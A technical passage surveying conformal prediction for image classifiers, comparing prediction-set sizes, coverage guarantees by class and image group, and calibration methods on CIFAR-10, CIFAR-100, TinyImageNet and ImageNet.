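The random number u in APS can make prediction sets larger. Boman points out that split conformal prediction doesn't need it for valid coverage, and that a tiny constant is enough to break ties. For example, if a network gives 99.9% to the correct label of almost every image, a random u spreads those labels' scores evenly between 0 and 0.999, so a 90% target puts the threshold near 0.9. For any uncertain image, APS then has to collect labels until their probabilities add up to about 0.9. With u fixed at 0.001, the same correct labels all score about 0.001, and the threshold stays close to zero unless the target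 exceeds the network's accuracy.

Once u was constant, APS gave smaller sets than RAPS and SAPS on CIFAR-10, the reverse of the order Huang and colleagues found. Boman used λ = 0.2 for every dataset without tuning it, which may have put RAPS and SAPS at a disadvantage.

The last two rows of the table use scores that measure distance. "Distance to the label" compares the network's list of probabilities with a list that puts 100% on the candidate label. "Distance to the class average" compares the image with the average of the calibration images with that label. On CIFAR-100, it compares the network's internal features, which are the numbers computed just before the logits. This score gave the smallest sets for all four networks Boman tested on CIFAR-100.

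The table shows the best of several versions of each distance score, which makes these scores look slightly better than they are. This selection can't explain the CIFAR-100 result, though, because three different versions of the class-average score all gave set sizes near three labels. The class-average score also uses the calibration images twice, once for the class averages and once for the threshold. Boman leaves each calibration image out of its own class average, but the average for a new image includes all of them. Because of this small difference, the rank argument behind the coverage guarantee doesn't strictly apply, since it requires calibration images and new images to be treated identically. Computing the class averages from separate images would make the proof valid again.

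### Accuracy, number of classes and the coverage target

The score that uses only ranks gives a clean view of what the classifier contributes. Let A_r be the share of images whose correct label is among the r most probable, and let k be the smallest number of labels for which A_k reaches 1 − α. Huang and colleagues prove that, with a very large calibration set, the average set size is

k − 1 + (1 − α − A_(k−1)) / (A_k − A_(k−1)).

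Suppose the correct label is ranked first for 70% of images, in the top two for 85% and in the top three for 92%. A 90% target lies between 85% and 92%, so k is 3 and the average set size is 2 + 5/7, or 2.71. Every image gets either two or three labels, depending on u.

As the coverage target rises, each further point adds more labels to the average set, because the images still to cover are those where the correct label ranks low. Angelopoulos and colleagues' ResNet-152 on ImageNet ranks the correct label first for 78.3% of images. Sets of nearly equal size reach 90% coverage with an average of 2.63 labels, and reaching 94% takes five labels per image. The first 11.7 points of extra coverage therefore add 1.63 labels per image, and the next four points add another 2.37. Similarly, on CIFAR-100, raising the target from 90% to 95% halves the number of misses and roughly doubles the average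 set size for RAPS and SAPS.

Small differences in accuracy can have large effects on set size when the coverage target is strict. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) reports ImageNet set sizes at 95% coverage for networks from the same family. With SAPS, sets averaged 2.87 labels for a ResNet-152 with 78.3% accuracy and 9.57 labels for a ResNet-34 with 73.3% accuracy.

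Accuracy measures only how often the correct label ranks first, so two networks with the same accuracy can rank it differently when their top answer is wrong and produce sets of different sizes. In Boman's CIFAR-100 experiments, a vision transformer was more accurate than an EfficientNet (86.74% against 85.22%), but its SAPS sets were larger on average (6.00 labels against 4.05). Boman's range of error rates depends on accuracy, but it is only slightly stricter for the transformer.

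More classes usually make the correct label harder to rank first, which indirectly increases set size under the rank-only score, even though its formula does not include the number of classes. Scores that add up probabilities are also affected directly, because more classes make a longer tail of small probabilities. Using ResNet-18 at 90% coverage, Huang and colleagues report average set sizes with APS of 2.42 labels on CIFAR-10, 10.03 on CIFAR-100 and 16.10 on ImageNet, compared with 2.18, 2.41 and 4.00 with SAPS.

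Suppose a classifier's top label is correct for 63% of TinyImageNet images. A one-label set can only contain the top label, so one-label sets can cover at most 63% of images. To reach 90% coverage, at least 27% of images need sets of two or more labels. The average set size is therefore at least 1.17, even if the remaining 10% of sets are empty. The true average will be higher, because some sets need many more than two labels and others contain several labels but miss the correct one.

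A prediction set can grow to include every label. *Conformal Prediction of Classifiers with Many Classes based on Noisy Labels* (2025) gives results on unaltered TinyImageNet images for methods that correct for wrong labels in the calibration set. One of these methods, from *Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels*, returned all 200 labels for every image, whether the score was LAC, APS or RAPS. Coverage was 100%, but the sets carried no information. The same method also returned all 100 labels on CIFAR-100.

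### Why some sets are empty

Good classifiers create the opposite problem when the coverage target is lower than their accuracy. Suppose a CIFAR-10 network classifies 9,400 of 10,000 images correctly and the user sets a 90% target. Returning the top label for every image would give 94% coverage. To bring coverage down to exactly 90%, a method has to leave out the correct label for another 400 images.

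With LAC, the threshold does this by excluding top labels with relatively low probabilities. If an image's top label falls below the threshold, so does every other label, and the set is empty. If the threshold is above 50%, no image can have two labels. If 300 of the network's 600 wrong answers also fall below that threshold, there are 9,300 singletons and 700 empty sets, an average of 0.93 labels per image. The average could be from 0.90 to 0.96, depending on how many wrong answers such a threshold excludes. The minimum is 0.90 because each of the 9,000 covered images has at least one label.

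Under the rank-only score, the formula gives 0.90/0.94, or about 0.96 labels. About 4% of sets are empty, and u alone determines which ones, regardless of how clear the image is.

An empty set always misses the correct label, but its meaning depends on the score. With LAC, it means that no label had a high enough probability, which is a reason to look at the image again. With APS and a random u, empty sets occur mainly when the network assigns one label a high probability. If the top label has a probability of 99.9% and the threshold is 0.95, a high u makes the set empty about 5% of the time. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that, with an ideal classifier and images that each have one clear answer, APS would return the correct label with probability 1 − α and an empty set with probability α.

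Many users replace empty sets with the top label. This can only raise coverage, so the guarantee still holds, but Chau and colleagues note that it also removes the warning an empty set gives. In the example with 10,000 images, the replacement brings coverage back to 94% and gives every image exactly one label, the same one the ordinary classifier would give.

A stricter coverage target is usually more informative for an accurate network. Boman suggests evaluating with α set to half the network's error rate, which for a network with 94% accuracy gives α = 3% and a target of 97%. Meeting that target requires more than one label for some images, and the larger sets show for which images the network's prediction is uncertain.

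The average set sizes in Huang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results are all above one, even at 90% coverage. According to their theorem, a rank-only score would give any network with at least 90% accuracy an average of one label or less. Either some of the networks were less than 90% accurate, or the scores gave uncertain images more labels than average coverage required, or both.

### Training a classifier to produce small sets

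Standard training rewards a network for giving the recorded label a high probability and does not account for set size. In 2021, David Stutz and colleagues proposed conformal training, which penalises large sets during training. The method simulates conformal prediction on small batches of training images, using some of the images to set a threshold and the others to form prediction sets.

The difficulty is that set size is a whole number. Neural networks learn by making small changes to their weights in whichever direction reduces the penalty. A tiny change in a label's score usually leaves the set as it was, so the count provides no direction. Conformal training therefore replaces the yes-or-no question of whether a label is in the set with a smooth curve, the sigmoid:

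membership(y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(q − s(y)) / τ)),

where q is the threshold, s(y) is the label's score and τ controls how gradual the curve is. A label far below the threshold counts as nearly one, a label exactly at the threshold counts as one half, and a label far above it counts as nearly zero. The sum over all labels is the smooth stand-in for set size.

The cat, dog, deer and frog image shows how far the stand-in can be from the true size. With LAC scores, a threshold of 0.80 and τ = 0.1, the memberships of these four labels are 0.95, 0.73, 0.38 and 0.18. The other six CIFAR-10 labels have a score of 1 and count as 0.12 each, so the total is 2.96, although the actual set contains two labels. If the classifier had 100 classes, 96 labels would count as 0.12 each and the total would be 13.7. A smaller τ brings the stand-in closer to the true size but flattens the curve everywhere except near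 the threshold, so most labels no longer influence training.

Jia and colleagues tracked the stand-in and the true set size while training a ResNet and a DenseNet on CIFAR-100 with this method. The stand-in stayed well above the true set size throughout training. This gap does not affect coverage, because the user still calibrates the finished network on fresh images. However, training may be reducing a number that has little to do with the size of the actual sets.

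Their alternative avoids the stand-in. It multiplies the usual penalty for each training image by the rank of the correct label, so an image whose correct label ranks fifth counts five times as much as one whose correct label ranks first. The idea is that a network that ranks correct labels higher will need fewer labels per set. These are the average set sizes on CIFAR-100 at 90% coverage, over ten runs:

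| Training method | ResNet, LAC | ResNet, APS | DenseNet, LAC | DenseNet, APS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.39 | 3.98 | 2.59 | 3.38 |
| CUT | 2.91 | 3.49 | 2.07 | 2.19 |
| Conformal training | 3.98 | 5.13 | 2.19 | 3.04 |
| Rank weighting | 2.68 | 3.08 | 2.04 | 2.34 |

CUT, an earlier method, penalises overconfidence by pushing the scores towards an even spread. Conformal training reduced the DenseNet's set sizes but increased the ResNet's, so it could give users larger sets than ordinary training would. The comparison comes from the developers of a rival method, and the performance of conformal training depends on settings such as τ.

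Jia and colleagues report that rank weighting reduces set size by 21.38% on average compared with the best alternative. Most of that reduction comes from Caltech-101, an easier dataset of everyday objects. On CIFAR-100, rank weighting reduces set size by 7.90%, 1.45% and 11.75% in three comparisons and increases it by 6.62% in the other, for an average reduction of less than 4%. For the DenseNet with LAC, the difference from CUT is smaller than the variation between runs.

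The theory behind rank weighting is also weaker than it looks. Jia and colleagues prove that, with K classes and n calibration images,

average set size ≤ average rank of the correct label + K · (1 − α + 1/(n + 1)).

For CIFAR-100 and a 90% target, the last term is more than 90. The bound therefore allows sets of over 90 labels, while the measured sets have two or three. They acknowledge that this term can be large but argue that it doesn't matter for training, because it is the same for every network. But lowering such a loose bound does not ensure smaller sets, so the support for the method comes from the experiments.

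### Temperature scaling and set size

Temperature scaling divides all logits by one number, T. This leaves the ranking of labels within an image unchanged, so it has no effect on a score that uses only ranks. For other scores, it can change how a label in one image compares with a label in another. Since all images share a threshold, this can change which labels enter the sets. Coverage remains at the target if the user recomputes the threshold after changing T.

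Changing the temperature T can reverse the order of LAC scores across images. For example, one CIFAR-10 image might have two labels with a logit of 20 and the rest at 0, so each of the two has a probability of 50%. Another might have one label with a logit of 3 and the rest at 0, which gives that label 69% and the better score. With T = 2, the first image's two labels still have 50% each, but the second image's top label drops to 33%. A threshold between the two scores would therefore admit only the second image's top label at T = 1, and only the first image's two labels at T = 2.

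Huang and colleagues varied T from 0.1 to 20 for a ResNet-152 on ImageNet and measured the size of the SAPS sets. The sets were smallest at T = 1.3, where the network's confidence also best matched its accuracy. This makes sense because SAPS uses only the top probability, and a more reliable one helps it tell clear images from confusing ones.

For APS, there is reason to expect the opposite. Most networks are overconfident, so calibrating them usually requires T above 1, which moves probability from the top label into the tail. Consider a CIFAR-100 image with a logit of 8 for one label and 0 for the other 99. At T = 1, the top label has a probability of 97%, enough to reach 95% on its own. At T = 1.5, its probability is 68%, and it takes 85 labels to reach 95%. The new threshold would offset some of this change, but better calibration does not necessarily make the sets smaller.

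*Aerial Image Classification in Scarce and Unconstrained Environments via Conformal Prediction* (2025) found that temperature scaling slightly reduced the median set sizes of APS and RAPS on a seven-class problem, to around 2.3 labels at a 90% coverage target. With seven classes, the tail of unlikely labels is short, so this result is a weak guide to CIFAR-100 or TinyImageNet.

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so no choice of T can recover their overall level. *Softmax is not Enough* restores some of this information by adjusting the scores with an "energy", a single number computed from all the logits. Across 16 ImageNet networks at 95% coverage, the adjustment reduced the average set size from 7.98 to 6.87 labels for APS, from 8.02 to 6.45 for RAPS and from 7.60 to 6.13 for SAPS. These reductions are larger than the differences in set size between the three scores.

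### Comparing set sizes fairly

Published average set sizes for the same score, dataset and type of network can differ by a factor of six. At 95% coverage on ImageNet, Huang and colleagues report 25.99 labels for APS with a ResNet-50, while *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* reports 4.09. The second figure is also far below the 12.3 labels that Angelopoulos and colleagues found at 90% coverage, which is an easier target. Whether a new score that needed ten labels at 95% coverage would seem better than APS therefore depends on which of the two 95% figures it is compared with.

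A fair comparison therefore uses the same trained network, stored probabilities and data splits for every score. The temperature must also be either the same for every score or the one that works best for each. Boman argues that set sizes from different papers are usually not comparable unless the model is exactly reproducible.

Papers also use the same name for different formulas. Huang and colleagues include the random number u in APS, while *Localized Conformal Prediction for Image Classification with Vision-Language Models* (2026) defines APS without u, which is equivalent to setting u = 1. Boman's results show that whether the method is randomised can matter more than the choice between APS, RAPS and SAPS. Without randomisation, Angelopoulos and colleagues' algorithm adds one more label after the running total reaches the threshold. Its sets are then never empty, but they are larger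 than necessary and coverage exceeds the target.

For a fair comparison of set sizes, all methods must have the same target coverage and achieve the same actual coverage. In the aerial-image experiment, APS and RAPS covered more images than the target required, so part of their larger set size came from the extra coverage. The methods also need the same rule for empty sets, because that rule affects both size and coverage. In the CIFAR-10 example with 94% accuracy, one LAC predictor averages 0.93 labels if empty sets stay empty and exactly one label if the top label replaces them. Leaving the sets empty lowers coverage by four percentage points.

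Choosing a setting such as λ requires images that aren't used to set the threshold, just as choosing between classifiers does. Huang and colleagues used 1,000 of their 5,000 calibration images to choose λ and the other 4,000 to set the threshold. APS has nothing to tune, so they used all 5,000 to set its threshold, which gave every method the same amount of labelled data.

Even under equal conditions, the average set size can misrepresent the typical set. *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (2025) also reports the share of sets with more than one label. For one ImageNet network, a baseline called Plug-In averaged 45 labels and RAPS averaged 3.2, yet only 46% of the Plug-In sets had more than one label, compared with 60% for RAPS. Plug-In's average was higher because some of its sets were very large. Its coverage was also higher, at 96.8% against 95.0%.

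Average set size also doesn't reflect which labels appear together. *Enhancing Conformal Prediction via Class Similarity* (2025) counts how many of CIFAR-100's 20 superclasses each set spans. The sets {maple, oak, pine} and {maple, girl, dolphin} both have three labels, but someone who receives the first at least knows the picture shows a tree.

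## Coverage for each class and each kind of image

A predictor can reach 90% coverage overall and still miss most images of one class. The CIFAR-10 test set has 1,000 images per class. Suppose that coverage is 95% for nine classes and 45% for cats. The prediction sets then contain the recorded label for 8,550 of the other images and 450 of the cats, or 9,000 of the 10,000 images. The predictor meets its 90% target even though the sets for more than half of the cats omit "cat".

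Coverage can fall further for a rare class than for a common one. If a class makes up a share π of all images, 90% overall coverage only ensures coverage of at least 1 − 0.1/π within it. This minimum is 50% for a class with a fifth of the images and zero for a class with a tenth or less, so the overall guarantee doesn't protect a rare class that a safety tool needs to catch.

Coverage also differs widely between classes in practice. Ding, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes*, applied standard conformal prediction to ImageNet with a 90% coverage target. Overall coverage was 89.8%, but it was 99.2% for flamingos and 50.8% for water jugs.

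### Four kinds of coverage

| Coverage | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α | 90% over all images |
| Class-conditional | P(Y ∈ C(X), given Y = y) ≥ 1 − α for every label y | 90% of cats, 90% of dogs and so on |
| Group-conditional | P(Y ∈ C(X), given group g) ≥ 1 − α for every group g | 90% of dark images and 90% of bright ones |
| Input-conditional | P(Y ∈ C(X), given X = x) ≥ 1 − α for every image x | 90% for this particular picture |

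For group-conditional coverage, the user defines the groups before calibration, using the image, its label or both. Class-conditional coverage is the special case in which each label is a group. Input-conditional coverage is much more demanding, because it requires 90% coverage in every group that anyone could define from the images alone.

Input-conditional coverage is also an awkward idea for clear photographs. Ding and colleagues point out that a picture of a dog always has the label "dog", so its label isn't random. Once the threshold is fixed, a method without randomisation either includes "dog" in the prediction set for that picture or leaves it out, so coverage is either 100% or 0%. Ding and colleagues consider class-conditional coverage the more natural goal for image classification.

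### Why no method can guarantee coverage for every image

Input-conditional coverage also runs into a mathematical limit. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, adapted a result by Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman to classification. The theorem has three premises:

- The method has a finite number of labelled images, drawn independently from one source.
- The guarantee must hold for every possible source, with no assumptions about how images and labels are related.
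- No exact image has a positive probability of appearing.

Under these conditions, a method with input-conditional coverage must include each label, right or wrong, with a probability of at least 1 − α for almost every image. With K classes, the average set size is therefore at least (1 − α)K. For a 90% target, the average set has at least nine labels on CIFAR-10, 90 on CIFAR-100 and 180 on TinyImageNet.

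The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the method leaves out "frog" more than 10% of the time for some family of images. We can make this family so small that the labelled data almost certainly contain none of its members. Imagine a second source of images that is identical except that every image in this family is a frog. Labelled data from the two sources almost always look the same, so the method still leaves out "frog" more than 10% of the time for this family. But "frog" is now the correct label, so coverage for these images is below 90%, and the guarantee fails for the second source.

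A trivial system can achieve 90% input-conditional coverage by returning all ten CIFAR-10 labels for a random 90% of images and an empty set for the rest. Its sets contain nine labels on average, and according to the theorem, no method with the same guarantee can have a smaller average.

Digital images don't strictly satisfy the third premise, since a finite number of pixels and brightness levels allows only finitely many images. This makes little difference in practice. Vovk notes that a method can calibrate on labelled copies of an image that has positive probability, but a 90% target would require at least nine copies. The proof also works almost unchanged if each image is merely very unlikely to appear in the labelled data.

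The theorem still allows weaker guarantees. If we assume, for example, that label probabilities change smoothly between similar images, coverage for each input can approach the target as the amount of data grows. Another option is to require coverage for groups of images instead of for each image.

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, examined how far this second option goes. They first required coverage of 1 − α in every group that makes up at least a share δ of the population, without naming the groups in advance. Standard conformal prediction achieves this if the user lowers the error rate from α to αδ, because even if all the misses fell in a single group of size δ, that group's error rate would be at most α. But 90% coverage in every group as large as one CIFAR-100 class, which is 1% of the images, would then require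 99.9% coverage overall and very large sets. They prove that essentially no method can do better, though their proof concerns intervals for predicted numbers, not sets of labels.

A useful guarantee becomes possible when the user restricts the groups. For a fixed list of groups that don't overlap, calibrating within each group is enough. For overlapping groups, Barber and colleagues give a method that uses the largest threshold among all permitted groups containing the new example. This gives reasonably small intervals only if the family of groups is simple compared with the amount of data. For groups made up of all examples within some distance of a central point, they prove that no method can beat the αδ approach when the number of dimensions is more than twice the number of labelled examples. A CIFAR image has 3,072 pixel values, so for such groups in pixel space, no method can beat the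 αδ approach with 1,535 or fewer labelled examples.

### A separate threshold for each class

Class-conditional coverage is achievable because the classes form a fixed list. The classwise method, which Vovk's 2012 paper also describes, groups the calibration images by recorded label and computes one threshold from each group. For a new image, it compares the score of "cat" with the cat threshold and the score of "dog" with the dog threshold. If the new image is a cat, its "cat" score is equally likely to have any rank among the cat scores, so the basic proof applies within each class.

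In the example with 45% coverage for cats, the cat threshold would have to rise until 90% of cat images score below it. The higher threshold also adds "cat" to more of the prediction sets for dogs and deer. The thresholds for the other nine classes can come down, since their 95% coverage exceeds the 90% target. Average set size may rise or fall, depending on which change has the larger effect.

Vovk tested the method on emails, with a 95% coverage target and 999 calibration messages. Over eight random splits, prediction sets based on a single threshold missed the true label for 3.6% of legitimate emails and 9.1% of spam. Using a separate threshold for each class brought both rates to about 5%.

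Two classes and 999 examples are favourable conditions. Each class now needs at least 1/α − 1 calibration images of its own, which is 9 for α = 0.1 and 99 for α = 0.01. If a class has fewer, its threshold is infinite and every prediction set includes its label.

The table shows the effect of this when half of the CIFAR test images, or half of TinyImageNet's 50 validation images per class, are used for calibration. The standard deviation, calculated from the Beta distribution, measures how much a class's coverage varies from one calibration set to another.

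| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration images per class | 500 | 50 | 25 |
| Score used as threshold, 90% target | 451st | 46th | 24th |
| Average coverage of a class | 90.0% | 90.2% | 92.3% |
| Standard deviation | 1.3 points | 4.1 points | 5.1 points |
| Threshold for a 99% target | 496th score | infinite | infinite |

On TinyImageNet with a 99% target, every set would contain all 200 labels. Calibrating on all 50 validation images per class would not help, because a finite threshold requires at least 99 per class. With 25 per class, the highest target with a finite threshold is 25/26, or 96.2%.

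A 90% target is possible, but coverage would vary between classes. The Beta distribution implies that about 54 of the 200 TinyImageNet classes (27%) would have true coverage below 90%, and about five would be below 80%. Classes that get a low threshold by chance keep it for as long as the predictor is in use.

*Macro-coverage* is a less demanding target. *Conformal Prediction with Macro-Coverage Guarantees* (2026) defines it as the average of the class coverages, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. The paper gives a method that guarantees this average with a finite calibration set. The target makes sense for datasets with many rare classes, but on the three benchmarks, where all classes are equally common, it is the same as marginal coverage. In the cat example, nine classes at 95% and one at 45% give a macro-coverage of 90%.

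### Pooling classes with similar scores

Ding and colleagues proposed clustered conformal prediction as a compromise between one threshold for all classes and one for each. It pools classes whose correct labels tend to get similar scores:

1. Divide the calibration images at random into two parts.
2. In the first part, describe each class by a few points of its score distribution: the values below which 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of its scores fall, plus the value for the target coverage if it isn't already on the list.
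3. Group classes with similar values, using a standard algorithm called k-means. Classes with more images have more influence on the groups. Classes with too few images stay out of the clusters.
4. In the second part, pool the images of each cluster and compute one threshold per cluster.
5. For a new image, admit each label whose score is no higher than its cluster's threshold. Labels outside the clusters use a threshold computed from all images in the second part.

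The clusters group classes by how well the classifier recognises them, so classes in the same cluster need not look alike. For example, maples and otters could share a threshold if they are equally hard to classify.

The method guarantees the target coverage for each cluster as a whole, but for each class only if all classes in the cluster have the same score distribution. If the share of scores below any given value differs by at most ε between classes in a cluster, coverage for each class is at least 1 − α − ε. With a 90% target and an ε of three percentage points, that is 87%. However, the user doesn't know ε and has to estimate it from the same scarce data.

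Ding and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50, pre-trained on ImageNet, on CIFAR-100. They used calibration sets averaging 10 to 150 images per class and aimed to keep at least 250 others per class to measure coverage. CIFAR-100 has only 100 test images per class, so they had to hold back images normally used for training. They set a coverage target of 90% and repeated the random split ten times.

Their main measure is the average class coverage gap, the distance between a class's coverage and the target, averaged over all classes. The table lists this gap in percentage points, followed by the average set size, both for the LAC score.

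| Calibration images per class | One threshold | One per class | One per cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.0 / 8.1 labels | 7.6 / 47.2 labels | 4.2 / 8.9 labels |
| 20 | 4.0 / 7.9 labels | 5.6 / 19.3 labels | 3.6 / 8.9 labels |
| 50 | 4.1 / 7.9 labels | 3.8 / 11.9 labels | 2.9 / 9.3 labels |
| 75 | 4.1 / 8.0 labels | 3.2 / 10.8 labels | 2.8 / 9.1 labels |

With ten images per class, separate thresholds produced sets of 47 labels and made coverage less even than a single threshold did. Clustering had no advantage at that size either. With 50 images per class, clustering reduced the gap from 4.1 to 2.9 points and added 1.4 labels to the average set. Some of the remaining gap is measurement noise, because measuring coverage on 250 images per class would produce an average gap of about 1.5 points even if every class had exactly 90% coverage.

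The results with APS were similar, but RAPS needed more data. Ding and colleagues recommend a single threshold when most classes have fewer than about ten calibration images, and clustering the classes when most have roughly 20 to 75. They consider a separate threshold for each class a good choice when even the rarest class has about 100. They stress that these boundaries depend on the data and the score.

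They did not test TinyImageNet, but their rule for choosing the number of clusters is easy to apply to it. With 25 calibration images per class, about 18 from each class would go to forming clusters. The remaining 1,364 or so images would be divided among nine clusters, about 150 to each. A threshold computed from 150 images varies much less than one computed from 25. But an average of 22 of the 200 classes would share each threshold, and some of those will differ from the rest of their cluster.

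### Using the labels of similar images

Pooling by class can't account for differences within a class. A turtle on sand and a turtle in murky water share a threshold, even if the network confuses only the second with other animals. Lavi, Shapira and Rappoport (2026), in *Cluster Frequency Conformal Prediction for Local Coverage*, group images instead of classes and change the probabilities instead of the threshold:

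1. Group the training images by the network's internal features.
2. Using one part of the calibration images, count how often each label occurs in each cluster. An image near several clusters contributes a fraction to each.
3. For a new image, average the label frequencies of the nearest clusters, giving closer clusters more weight.
4. Blend this average with the classifier's own probabilities. The classifier counts for more if the image lies between clusters or if the nearby clusters contain few calibration images.
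5. Use the blended probabilities in LAC, APS, RAPS or SAPS, with one threshold computed from the other calibration images.

If 30% of the calibration images near a new picture are otters and 50% are seals, both labels get a substantial probability even if the classifier is very confident about "seal". Because the method ends with a single threshold, it guarantees only marginal coverage, so coverage for each class needs to be checked by experiment.

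The CIFAR-100 experiment used a ResNet-50 with about 60% accuracy, a 90% coverage target and five random splits of the test images. Each split had 75 images per class for calibration and 25 for evaluation. In these results, which use LAC, "Neighbourhood" is an earlier method that gives more weight to calibration images similar to the new one.

| Method | Classes with measured coverage of at least 90% | Average set size | Shortfall of the worst class |
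|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold | 51.6% | 8.0 | 22.8 points |
| One per class | 56.8% | 11.2 | 16.4 points |
| One per cluster of classes | 53.4% | 9.7 | 20.4 points |
| Neighbourhood | 56.6% | 8.9 | 16.4 points |
| Cluster frequency | 59.2% | 7.9 | 19.6 points |

Cluster frequency also had the highest share of classes with at least 90% coverage when used with the other three scores, and in 15 of 16 comparisons across four datasets. On CIFAR-100, though, the differences are small compared with the uncertainty. The 95% confidence interval for the 59.2% figure is ±5.7 points and overlaps with those of all the other methods.

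The measure is also hard to interpret. A class with 25 test images counts as reaching 90% only if at least 23 of them are covered. If every class had a true coverage of 90%, only about 54% of classes would pass by chance. If true coverage were 92% everywhere, about 68% would pass. A method could therefore gain several points on this measure by slightly raising overall coverage, without making coverage more even.

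On CIFAR-100, the clearest benefit of the cluster-frequency sets was their smaller size with APS, at 8.3 labels compared with 11.1 for a single threshold. With RAPS and SAPS, they were larger than the single-threshold sets.

The method also covered some classes poorly. Coverage was 74.4% for turtles and 78.4% for possums with APS, compared with 81.6% and 86.4% with the neighbourhood method, whose sets for these classes were much larger. Turtles are as common as any other class in CIFAR-100, so rarity is not the reason. Lavi and colleagues suggest that the network's features for these animals are ambiguous, or that averaging over clusters and using a single threshold hides what is unusual about them. If turtles were the dangerous class in a safety application, covering more classes well would not make up for poor coverage of turtles.

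### Measuring coverage by class

The simplest check is to compute coverage separately for each class, but there may be too few images to measure it precisely. With half of TinyImageNet's validation images left for evaluation, each class has 25, so each image changes its class's measured coverage by four percentage points. If true coverage were 90% for all 200 classes, about seven would still measure below 80% by chance, so the class with the lowest measured coverage may not have lower true coverage than the others.

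*Predicted Class Correction* (2026), which develops thresholds for classes without calibration data, reports coverage for the worst-covered class only on datasets with a median of more than 30 evaluation images per class. For datasets with fewer images per class, it pools classes of similar frequency into groups of at least 200 images. Pooling makes the estimates more stable, but a group can have good coverage overall even if one of its classes is badly covered.

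Averages over classes can hide the same problem. In the cat example, the average class coverage gap is nine points, because the gap is five points for each of nine classes and 45 for cats. A predictor with 99% coverage for five classes and 81% for the other five has the same average gap and the same overall coverage, but its worst class has 81% coverage instead of 45%. The gap also counts coverage above the target as an error, although missing a label is usually more dangerous than covering too many images. A safety evaluation should therefore report the average gap, the lowest class coverage, and the number of images used to measure that lowest coverage.

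### Measuring coverage by set size and difficulty

Class-based measures say nothing about whether coverage is lower for confusing images than for clear ones. Angelopoulos and colleagues proposed dividing the test images by the size of their prediction sets and reporting the largest difference between coverage and target in any group. This is more useful than overall coverage to someone who sees the set but not the true label. (Errors among singletons are a separate problem, covered in the next section.)

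The groups can be very uneven in size. Jang and Lee (2026) point out in *Quantifying and Improving Adaptivity in Conformal Prediction through Input Transformations* that coverage is unreliable in a group with few images, while a group with most of the images will be close to the target almost automatically. A method that returns exactly five labels every time also gets a perfect result without adapting to the image at all, because it has only one group, and that group's coverage is the marginal coverage.

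Another approach groups images by the rank of the correct label, as a measure of difficulty. A classifier with 80% accuracy ranks the correct label first for 80% of images, so these groups are uneven too. Rank also largely determines coverage. Almost any method covers an image whose correct label ranks first, but only a very large set covers one whose correct label ranks fiftieth, so no useful predictor can have 90% coverage at every rank.

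Jang and Lee instead add random noise to each image several times and measure how much the classifier's probabilities change. They call an image easy if the probabilities stay nearly the same. They then sort the images by this measure and divide them into groups of equal size, without using the true labels.

On ImageNet with a 90% target, the largest difference between coverage and target in any difficulty group, averaged over nine networks, was 30.4 points for LAC, 15.5 for RAPS, 14.8 for SAPS and 6.5 for APS. Coverage can exceed a 90% target by at most ten points, so LAC's coverage must have been around 60% in its worst groups. This is the drawback of LAC's small average sets. Using a separate LAC threshold for each difficulty group reduced the difference to 5.0 points, but the comparison favors this method because it calibrates on the same kind of groups that the test uses.

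Stability under noise is an imperfect measure of difficulty. If a network confidently mistakes a pickup truck for an automobile and small changes don't affect its answer, the image counts as easy. Jang and Lee did not test the CIFAR datasets or TinyImageNet.

### Searching for badly covered regions

The measures above require someone to choose the groups, whereas the worst-slab test searches for a badly covered group automatically. *Knowing what you know* (Cauchois, Gupta and Duchi, 2020) treats each image as a point in the network's feature space. A slab is the set of images between two parallel boundaries perpendicular to a randomly chosen direction. The test computes the lowest coverage in any slab that contains at least a chosen share of the images, here 20%, and repeats this for 1,000 directions.

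Their CIFAR-10 experiment used a ResNet-50 with 92.5% accuracy and 256 features per image. They used 6,000 of the 10,000 test images to fit a threshold that varies with the features, 3,000 to calibrate it and 1,000 to evaluate the sets, with a coverage target of 95%. They compared this variable threshold with standard conformal prediction and with APS.

On ImageNet, worst-slab coverage was 3 to 5 points higher with the variable threshold than with the standard method, and 5 to 7 points higher with APS. The improvements on CIFAR-10 were smaller. Cauchois and colleagues attribute this to the dataset being easy, with a classifier so accurate that a single label nearly reaches the target coverage for most images.

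The test tends to overstate coverage violations when there are few images, as *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) confirms. Even if true coverage is 95% everywhere, measured coverage in a slab with 200 of the 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images has a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, and the lowest of many slabs is likely to be low partly by chance. To correct for this, *Conformal Prediction Assessment* (2026) describes finding the worst slab with one part of the test images and measuring its coverage with another. Splitting 1,000 images in half would leave only about 100 in the slab and raise the standard deviation to 2.2 points.

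The test can also miss real problems. Cats make up 10% of CIFAR-10, so at least half of a slab with 20% of the images must be other classes. In the example with 45% coverage for cats and 95% for everything else, even a slab that contained every cat would have 70% coverage. Failures scattered across the feature space, or concentrated in a region with a curved boundary, would be averaged with even more well-covered images.

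A newer test replaces slabs with a second classifier, which learns to predict from the image whether the prediction set contains the correct label. *Colorful Pinball* (2025) explains that if coverage is 90% for every image, no classifier can do better than always predicting "90%". If the second classifier does better on new images, coverage must depend on the image. If it doesn't, coverage may still depend on the image, because the second classifier may be too weak to find the pattern. With 1,000 test images and 90% coverage, it can learn from only about 100 images whose sets lack the correct label.

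## Whether a small set means a reliable prediction

The scores described earlier aim to give harder images larger prediction sets, but the coverage guarantee does not ensure that they do, because it averages over sets of all sizes. If harder images reliably got larger sets, a small set would indicate an easy image, which classifiers usually get right. A system could then act on every singleton automatically and treat all other images with more care.

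### Errors among singletons

Suppose a predictor with a 90% target returns 8,000 singletons for 10,000 images and misses the recorded label of 1,000 images in total. The misses can fall in very different places:

| Misses among 8,000 singletons | Error rate of singletons | Misses among 2,000 other sets | Error rate of other sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 10% | 200 | 10% |
| 200 | 2.5% | 800 | 40% |

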